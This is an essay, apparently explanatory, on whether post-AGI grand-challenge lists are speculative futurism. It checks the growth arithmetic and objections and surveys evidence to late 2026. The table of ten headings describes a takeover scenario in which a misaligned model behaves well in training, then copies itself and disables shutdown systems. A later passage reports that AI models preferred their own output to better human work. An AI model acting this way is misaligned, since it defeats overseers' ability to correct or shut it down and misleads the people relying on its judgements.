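# The sceptical case that lists of post-AGI grand challenges are speculative futurism

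## What the lists contain and the argument behind them

Since about 2023, several researchers, a group of economists and the head of an AI company have published lists of problems that very capable AI could bring, besides the loss of human control over AI systems. The lists cover new weapons, seizures of power, the legal standing of AI systems that might have feelings, and claims to resources in space. Most of these problems would arise around or after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Critics call the lists speculative futurism, meaning guesses about a remote world that should not influence anyone's work today.

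The best-known list, in William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), has ten headings. It calls the problems grand challenges, meaning developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most of what could go wrong, and much of what could go right, lies outside alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. They wrote against a view common among people who expect superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. On that view everything depends on alignment, because humanity loses control for good if it fails and the aligned AI solves whatever problems remain if it succeeds.

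MacAskill and Moorhouse set a fairly high bar for AGI. In a footnote, they adopt a definition that requires a system to outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

### A century of change between 1925 and 1935

To illustrate, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything that science, technology and politics produced between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. On that schedule, a pilot crosses the Pacific without stopping in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, which really lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took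 part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise why the exercise proves little if taken literally. If every process in history ran ten times faster, people included, the same events would follow in the same order and nobody would be worse placed to deal with them. A seven-month world war, for example, would have to be fought by soldiers and generals who also lived at ten times the normal speed. Their argument therefore depends on a second version, in which technology speeds up and people do not. They picture the century with all its actual inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

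They also have a small real example of an institution that kept to its normal schedule in an emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' public notice of its advisory committee meetings. Possibly because of this rule, its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

All this concerns how a tenfold speed-up would affect human decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse need a longer argument to show that such a speed-up is likely.

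### The argument in seven steps

1. AI systems match human researchers. Between them they can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in March 2025, thought this likely within two decades and possible well within one.
2. AI research effort keeps growing. The phrase covers all the research-relevant thinking that AI systems do, counted in equivalent human researchers. On the trends of early 2025 it would grow at least 25-fold a year, against about 4 percent for human researchers. A very rapid and sustained rise in the combined capabilities of AI systems is an intelligence explosion.
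3. Technology speeds up. With so much more research labour available, the world makes a century's worth of progress in ten years or less. This is a technology explosion: a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, caused by AI research labour.
4. Industry follows. AI and robots replace human labour in mines, factories and power plants, so factories can build more factories without waiting for workers. The result is an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained rise in the growth rate of industry.
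5. Human institutions do not speed up. AI advisers may help a great deal, but people still have to read the advice and agree on what to do, and legislatures and treaty conferences keep their timetables.
6. Hard-to-reverse decisions crowd together. Institutions normally learn by trial and error over decades, and there are no longer decades to learn in.
7. Some preparation cannot wait until superintelligence exists to help with it.

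MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the technology explosion alone would produce most of their challenges, so a reader who doubts that robots will soon build factories can reject the industrial explosion and still accept most of the list. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2100 at better than even, and think one could quite possibly start by 2035.

The last step needs the most defence, because the obvious reply is to leave the other problems to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reply in some cases. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today achieves little. They say much the same of atomically precise manufacturing (building objects by placing molecules exactly, often called nanotechnology), which they expect to come late.

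Other problems would arrive too early for this. A would-be dictator might seize a country with the help of moderately capable AI, and any superintelligence built there afterwards would answer to him. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of a vastly larger world economy to a 20 percent chance of controlling all of it, which gives both a reason to sign a treaty now, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, and a politician or chief executive who takes office shortly before the explosion will probably still be in office when it comes.

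The preparations the lists propose are mostly ordinary. Governments would let civil servants use the strongest AI models, keep data centres spread across democratic countries, and start work on the law of asteroid mining. The lists also include research into what rights, if any, AI systems should have.

### The ten headings

In the table, "AI takeover" means misaligned AI systems gaining control over humanity. "Digital minds" are AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally.

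| Heading | An example from MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned model behaves well during training, then copies itself and disables the systems meant to shut it down. |
| Highly destructive technologies | Armed drones the size of insects, one for every person on Earth, fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. |
| Power-concentrating mechanisms | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials, who can desert him, with AI systems that always obey. |
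| Value lock-in mechanisms | Two states bind their automated armies to a treaty that runs for ever, even if both come to regret it. |
| AI agents and digital minds | Under a rule of one vote per AI system, most political power goes to whichever system copies itself fastest. |
| Space governance | One country or company takes the resources of the Solar System first and comes to dominate the rest without attacking anyone. |
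| New competitive pressures | Countries that skip safety precautions grow faster, and careful countries lower their standards to keep up. |
| Epistemic disruption | Anyone can recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists to argue for a falsehood. |
| Abundance | Average incomes more than double, but the gains may go to a few. |
| Unknown unknowns | A breakthrough in physics or ethics overturns how people understand the other nine headings. |

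The challenges range from near-term legal questions to intergalactic travel. Under AI agents, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who should pay when an agent causes harm, a question a court could face this year. Under space governance, they calculate that the minimum energy needed to send ten billion one-kilogram probes towards other galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. Even if a critic finds the probe calculation absurd, that is not an argument against the question about liability.

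AI takeover heads the list but gets only a few paragraphs, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think other writers have covered it well. The list also includes abundance, an opportunity that governments could waste. Another heading, epistemic disruption, covers AI's effects on how people reason and what they believe, which they expect to be positive overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for a couple of months. The same persuasive skill could presumably promote false beliefs.

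Many of the entries have little to do with AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with the problems of the Industrial Revolution, few of which were about steam engines. Nuclear weapons are on the list because a much larger industrial base could produce much larger arsenals. As a precedent, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

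Addressing one entry can also make another harder to address, which is part of the case for studying them together. If AI systems had the right to own property and make contracts, they might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, but those rights would also put a hostile AI in a stronger position. Concern for the welfare of AI systems could rule out some methods of aligning them. Merging all AGI development into one project would ease the race between companies but put enormous power in one place.

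### Other lists, other premises

Holden Karnofsky looked beyond misalignment before MacAskill and Moorhouse did. His *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023) named six issues: misaligned AI, power imbalances, the early uses of AI, new life forms, policies and norms that might persist through rapid change, and the speed of development. Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect on society compares with that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thinks AI could deliver hundreds of years of scientific advance in a few months, a bolder assumption than a century of progress in a decade.

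Yet Karnofsky doubts that today's answers about which digital entities should have rights, or which uses of AI should come first, would hold up in a radically different world. He would like to see more work on such questions, but he ranks misaligned AI above them. So a person can fully accept that progress will be explosive and still be unsure that preparing early for the rest of the list will achieve much.

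Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) lists projects for researchers in four parts: governance during explosive growth, the quality of public reasoning, the sentience and rights of digital minds, and backup plans for misaligned AI together with cooperation between AI systems. In the governance part, Finnveden says that explosive growth underlies most of his concerns, and he proposes a project to investigate the case for and against it. The part on digital minds starts instead from the premise that sentient AI may plausibly exist soon, which could be true even if the economy grows at its usual rate.

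Economists also have a list of grand challenges. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) name nine for economists to study: economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength against other states), information flows, safety risks, human well-being, and the transition itself. None of them concerns outer space or the moral status of AI.

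The agenda also sets a lower threshold. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who summarised it, reports that it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would easily clear that threshold, but so would much less dramatic change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an explosion is likely, whereas Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ask how economists could detect the early signs of one and what bottlenecks would hold it back. A public statement that the three economists helped to organise in 2026 was also guarded. According to Forbes (2026), it said that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".

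In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about and lists five dangers: the newcomers could have hostile aims of their own, terrorists could use them to cause destruction, a dictator or a company could use them to seize power, they could disrupt the economy, and the world could change too fast in ways nobody foresaw.

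Amodei assumes as much about AI itself as anyone does. But a century of progress compressed into a decade appears only in the last of his five groups of risks, which he calls a catchall for unknown unknowns. The first four would need very capable AI and little else. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, base their whole argument on that compressed progress. Amodei adds that he does not mean to convey certainty, or even likelihood, about any of the risks he lists.

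### Where the objections enter

These differences matter because the main objections to the lists target different parts of the argument. Sceptics about growth deny that AI research effort can keep multiplying, or that technology and industry would speed up much if it did. If they are right, decisions would not be concentrated in a short period as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. That would weaken the case for some items on the lists more than others. A coup carried out with obedient machines, for example, requires capable AI and a willing plotter, but no particular rate of economic growth.

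Critics who trace the lists to science fiction question how "many hard decisions" became these ten headings in particular, and suspect that novels and films supplied some of the entries. They can make this objection while accepting all seven steps. The complaint about testability applies to the forecasts of an intelligence explosion and a technology explosion, since it is hard to say how anyone could find evidence against them except by waiting. It applies even more to a heading such as unknown unknowns, which is not meant to predict anything specific.

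The other two objections concern the claim that preparation cannot wait. People who work on the present harms of AI can accept that an explosion is possible and still think that money and attention do more good when directed to people AI systems already hurt. Researchers who put alignment first usually believe in the explosion, and say that an AI takeover would make every other item on the list irrelevant. Their position is hard to combine with scepticism about growth, because a critic who thinks explosive progress is unlikely has much less reason to rank AI takeover above everything else.

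## The growth calculation behind a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse do most of their growth arithmetic in the footnotes of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they convert growth in AI research effort into years of technological progress. Readers can repeat the steps with a calculator. The arithmetic contains a few small errors, but none invalidates the result, which depends much more on one assumption about laboratories and experiments. The paper discusses that assumption in only one footnote.

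### How fast research effort grows

The 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort, compared with 4 percent for human researchers, combines two trends from early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Because these effects multiply, AI companies could run 25 times as many copies of an equally able model each year.

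MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. The ratio of doubling times is only about 80, since AI research effort would double in about two and a half months and human effort in almost 18 years.

The tenfold fall in cost depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that doubling effective training compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model of the same ability. But in a footnote they calculate that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute, which would mean AI research effort grows about 8-fold a year. Prices support the tenfold fall, since the cost of matching GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell about 500-fold in under three years.

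The argument depends on growth after parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much research as all human researchers. In the conservative case, the largest training runs have stopped growing for lack of electric power, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient and the hardware for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive case, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

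### How much growth a century in a decade needs

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation with which economists relate research to technology:

growth rate of technology = a × R^L ÷ A^b

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and a is a constant. L accounts for the work that researchers duplicate when working in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse set L at 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about 30-fold. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. They set it at 2.4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year when research effort grows by 4 percent a year.

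The equation has a convenient property. Call A^b the stock of ideas. Each year the stock rises by an amount proportional to R^L, whatever the value of b. A fast decade and an ordinary century start from the same stock and have to reach the same stock, so R^L added up over the ten fast years must equal R^L added up over the hundred ordinary ones. If n is the normal growth rate of effort and r is the rate needed during the decade, both compounding continuously, then

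e^(100Ln) − 1 = (n/r)(e^(10Lr) − 1)

The exponent b has dropped out. The familiar objection that ideas get harder to find does not change the requirement, because they get harder to find by the same amount on both routes.

With n = 0.04, the equation gives the middle two columns below. The last column uses the same equation to show how many ordinary years of progress would fit into ten years in the conservative case.

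| L | Growth in effort needed each year | Increase needed over the decade | Progress in the conservative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0-fold | about 900-fold | about 310 years |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | about 2,700-fold | about 280 years |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | about 27,000-fold | about 220 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade needs a 600-fold increase in research effort, but their own value of L gives 2,700-fold. They reach the lower figure by assuming that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which makes research ten times faster, and then grows 40 percent a year. The early jump makes the required increase much smaller because the extra researchers work for the whole ten years, whereas with smooth growth most of the effort arrives near the end.

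The rest of the gap comes from compounding. Effort that grows 4 percent a year multiplies about 55-fold in a century. The accelerated decade has to match that, but 40 percent annual growth multiplies effort only 29-fold in ten years. With the right multiplier, the route with the jump needs about 1,200-fold growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a figure for smooth growth of one doubling a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. By the equation above, that would produce about 80 years of progress instead of 100.

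None of these corrections changes the conclusion, because growth of 5-fold a year exceeds every rate in the table. Even with the less favourable conversion from training to running costs, growth in the conservative case would be about 3.2-fold a year, which is still enough.

A later sentence in the paper contains a larger slip. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and compare it with a "ten billion-fold" increase in AI research capability in the conservative case. Their own table correctly gives ten million, since fivefold annual growth over ten years comes to about 9.8 million. Ten billion would require tenfold annual growth. The correction reduces their safety margin from a million to a thousand. At L = 0.5, with the same tenfold allowance for experiments, the requirement is 270,000-fold and the margin is less than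 40.

### When experiments cannot keep up

So far the calculation counts only the thinking that goes into research. Researchers also need microscopes, test plants, patients for drug trials and time for results to come in. If AI multiplies the thinking and everything else stays the same, experiments will at some point limit the pace of research.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. Suppose thinking T and physical inputs P both start at 1 and have equal weight. Economists would often write research output as

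output = (½T^k + ½P^k)^(1/k), where k = (s − 1)/s

and s is the elasticity. When s is below 1, k is negative, so T^k shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of 2^(s/(1−s)) times P. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking raises research output at most 2-fold. At 0.9 the ceiling is 512-fold. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling.

The next table uses this output in place of R in the idea production function. In this calculation, L stays at 0.75, AI research effort grows 5-fold a year, and physical inputs stay constant for the whole decade.

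| Elasticity | Ceiling on research output, equal weights | Progress in ten years, equal weights | Progress in ten years, thinking weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | about 13 years | about 18 years |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | about 21 years | about 35 years |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | about 55 years | about 109 years |
| 1 | none | about 103 years | about 171 years |

The weight of 0.7 comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who base it on labour's share of American research spending. They include physical inputs in a footnote but assume an elasticity of exactly 1. This means that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which is the point in dispute. The assumption keeps their allowance for experiments modest, at a further 3.7-fold increase in thinking at the start and then growth about 43 percent faster. If the true elasticity is 0.9, their conclusion roughly holds with their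 preferred weights. If it is 0.5, ten million times as much thinking produces only somewhat more progress than a usual decade.

In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with suggesting that AI researchers would do the easily divided work first and then run out of tasks that can be done in parallel. In that model, the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so a ten million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case then "no longer seems clear". Their position is slightly weaker than that, because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, progress over the ten years is about 7 times faster on average, which gives 70 years of progress in a decade, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

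The main text gives several reasons why experiments would not hold research back so badly, and the formula helps show how much difference each one makes.

Simulation can replace some experiments, which amounts to a higher elasticity or a smaller weight on physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. AlphaFold is a strong example, but it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and fields without such data would have to collect it first.

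AI could also choose and design experiments far better than people do. In the formula, an experiment that teaches scientists ten times as much counts as ten experiments, so the ceiling rises tenfold. The size of the gain depends on how much people's choices can be improved. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models researchers who pick one hypothesis at a time from a pool in which most are useless. Someone who identifies the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, and otherwise picks at random, takes at most ten times as long as someone who always picks correctly. In the simulations, a perfect chooser took 902 units of time to finish with slow tests and 9.4 with tests a hundred times faster. Test speed limits progress this much partly because the simulated researchers cannot invent a quicker test or run many at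 once. Still, the model shows that choosing experiments well saves only the time that people now spend on the wrong ones.

The reply to the objection that progress would be uneven is that overall speed is an average across fields, so faster progress in mathematics and computer science could offset a lack of progress in medicine. This works as a defence of the average, though MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. It is a weaker defence of the list of grand challenges. A century of progress in pure mathematics would not give anyone new weapons. If the fields that speed up are those that need no laboratory, the challenges that depend on biology, manufacturing or spaceflight will arrive later than the average suggests.

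The remaining reply is that capital could grow too. If laboratories and equipment multiply, the ceiling rises in proportion, so this reply would work even at a low elasticity. But building them takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, and in their toy example the number of automated factories grows by 75 percent every two years. At that pace, there would be about 16 times as many laboratories after a decade. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the decade would then contain about 33 years of progress.

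The toy example also assumes that the industrial explosion has begun. The technology explosion can produce most of the challenges without an industrial one only if thinking substitutes well for physical inputs. Otherwise, it has to come after the industrial explosion, and anyone who doubts that robots will soon run factories has reason to doubt both explosions.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

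In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks a stronger claim than MacAskill and Moorhouse need. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and he separates the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he finds highly contentious but worth serious consideration. The conservative case is close to one of these weaker claims, since it involves only ten years of steady and very rapid growth, without self-improvement or acceleration.

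Thorstad first argues that claims of such rapid growth start out improbable and so need a great deal of evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The comparison is a fair criticism of Bostrom's model. It also applies, less strongly, to the conservative case, because growth that has been rapid for several years can slow within the next ten.

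Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to spend far more on research to keep up the pace. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. This is a serious point about AI self-improvement, but it has little force against the claim of a century of progress in a decade because, under the equation, an ordinary century of research would meet the same difficulty.

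Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger here. Eliminating nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time makes it only ten times faster. He applies the same reasoning to mines, factories and power supplies, and says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth. He is right, but slower growth can still be substantial. The entries in the elasticity table range from 13 to 171 years of progress, and all except those without a ceiling describe a bottleneck.

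He also argues from physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this in their conservative case, which assumes that training runs stop growing. But they still assume that the hardware for running models grows a thousandfold over the decade. Without that growth, AI research effort would grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold in total. That would still just meet the 2,700-fold requirement at L = 0.75, with little to spare for slow experiments.

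Thorstad's last argument is that improvements in hardware increase intelligence very little. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In all of them, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid most of this objection by counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence, since twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of the same model. But they assume that useful research effort rises in line with the number of copies, and they admit that people could disagree about this.

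The rest of Thorstad's paper responds to two philosophers. David Chalmers argued that a system's ability to design intelligent systems would rise in proportion to its own intelligence. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who could not. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people as clever as Turing never designed a computer.

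Bostrom modelled the speed of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get an intelligence explosion, he assumed that the difficulty falls as AI becomes more capable. One reason he gave was the history of computer hardware, which he supposed had kept doubling in performance with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen enormously. Bostrom's other reasons were that AI could read more, run on better hardware or improve through a single clever insight. Thorstad finds some of these plausible as sources of progress, but none sufficient for an explosion.

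These replies to Chalmers (2010) and Bostrom (2014) are convincing, but Thorstad's paper came out before MacAskill and Moorhouse published their calculation, and it does not settle whether ten years of 5-fold growth is possible or what such growth would achieve.

### When AI improvement sustains itself

Thorstad's arguments apply most directly to the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the resulting better AI improves it further, without more hardware. Such a loop can easily die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including the people designing the next photocopier, but this did not lead to runaway improvement in photocopiers.

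A precise condition appears in the work of Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use elasticities in the ordinary sense, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose that algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. The rate at which researchers find further improvements may change for two reasons:

- Existing algorithms are better, which can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. Call this effect x.
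- AI models become more capable by y percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises the rate of improvement by z percent. The combined effect is y × z.

Progress accelerates by itself if x + yz is greater than 1. At exactly 1 growth stays exponential, and below 1 it slows down. If x is 0.3, y is 0.8 and z is 0.5, the total is 0.7 and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and z rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. All three numbers can change along the way, so progress may accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

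If AI does all the research and nothing else is in short supply, the idea production function gives a self-sustaining loop only when L is greater than b. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, 0.75 for L and 2.4 for b, are far from meeting this condition. Research would have to be much more productive in software than in technology generally. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates suggesting that it is, with a doubling of research effort more than doubling software performance, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

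Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI was to the threshold in 2026. To reach it, AI would need one extra point on a standard index of AI capabilities to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They put the actual increase at about 9 percent and rising, still below the threshold, but they do not rule out that AI will reach it soon.

More copies of an AI researcher may not be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better software: each unit of computing power does more research, and the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The tasks in the model complement one another, so without the second benefit, the tasks that still need a person limit how much extra AI labour can speed up research. An AI that wrote perfect code but could not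 judge which research direction was promising would be limited in this way.

### The dispute over computing power

AI research also needs experiments, which use computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether a shortage of computing power would stop the software loop. They assume a fixed stock of hardware and an AI that can fully replace human AI researchers. If thinking and research compute are easy to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution above 1), an explosion is possible provided that new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without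 AI.

One attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers used data from four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, the two must be good substitutes. The simplest version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, easily high enough for an intelligence explosion.

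The other version counts experiments close in size to the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though computing power was getting cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

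The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They knew the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, so they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They point out that this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

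The two versions rest on different views of how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think small experiments are enough for clever researchers to learn what they need. Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, takes this side. In that paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones. Sceptics answer that some algorithms work in small models and fail in large ones, so somebody eventually has to run the large test. Better algorithms do not make such tests more plentiful, because they increase the effective computing power available for research and that used in the largest models by the same proportion.

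Forethought also argues that a century of progress in a decade does not require a software feedback loop. Its conservative case leaves the loop out, so AI research effort would still grow 5-fold a year even if limited computing power prevented a software explosion. That is correct, but if the need for large experiments limits progress in AI, where a test is a computer program, it would be surprising if it mattered less in medicine or materials science. An elasticity of substitution near zero between research effort and computing power in AI would therefore count against the whole calculation.

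### Whether research comes first

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch AI, questioned the order of events. They argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation of ordinary work throughout the economy, not from research. A researcher's job draws on many skills, including planning over long periods and handling physical equipment, and an AI that had all of them could do most other jobs as well. Economies also grow by accumulating machines and buildings as well as through research, and AI workers would add to output in every industry at once.

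Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. They allow that AI's narrow capabilities could improve very quickly while its broad ones improve more slowly, in which case an explosion inside AI companies would have a much weaker effect outside them.

Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* reaches a similar position by looking at hardware. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better machines. Even if they were, a million times as many software engineers would soon run short of chips and electricity, which take the whole economy to supply. He therefore thinks that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can, and that recent growth gives some reason to doubt it.

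Erdil and Barnett's argument is compatible with explosive growth, but that growth would be easier to notice. An intelligence explosion led by research could begin inside a few companies and reach everyone else as a sudden flood of inventions. One led by broad automation would show up early in employment, investment and factory construction, and governments would have watched it for some years before facing the hardest decisions. Institutions would still be slower than the technology, but they would have less excuse for being surprised, and the case for settling distant questions before the growth begins would be weaker.

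## What the evidence to late 2026 shows about explosive progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse took the inputs to their growth calculation from early-2025 trends, and researchers have since remeasured several of them. The results bear on three separate claims: that AI models are quickly becoming more capable, that AI is speeding up research, and that the economy is changing fast. People on both sides tend to merge these into the single question of whether AI progress is explosive. By December 2026 there was very strong evidence of rising capability, fairly good evidence of faster research inside AI companies, and almost no evidence of a transformed economy.

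### Longer tasks and harder theorems

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to do the tasks it gives the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

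MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed a doubling time of seven months, which multiplies the horizon 3.3-fold in a year, compared with tenfold for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. At the seven-month rate, the best model of November 2026 would have had a horizon of about seven hours, but public models reached up to 27 hours.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and long tasks of that kind are scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more. In November it added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's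 staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Checkable answers have taken AI furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the proof alarmed many people in the AI industry.

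A few months earlier, the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had argued in an essay that the mathematical results AI companies were advertising were less novel than they looked (Gebru and Bender 2026, in *「超知能」近づく？*, roughly "Is superintelligence getting closer?"). They may have been right about some of those results, but that criticism is very hard to apply to the proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Still, a proof requires no laboratory, so it is evidence of how well AI can think but provides little evidence of how far thinking can replace experiments.

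Ordinary research work is messier, and models do worse at it. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, to the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of the six met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

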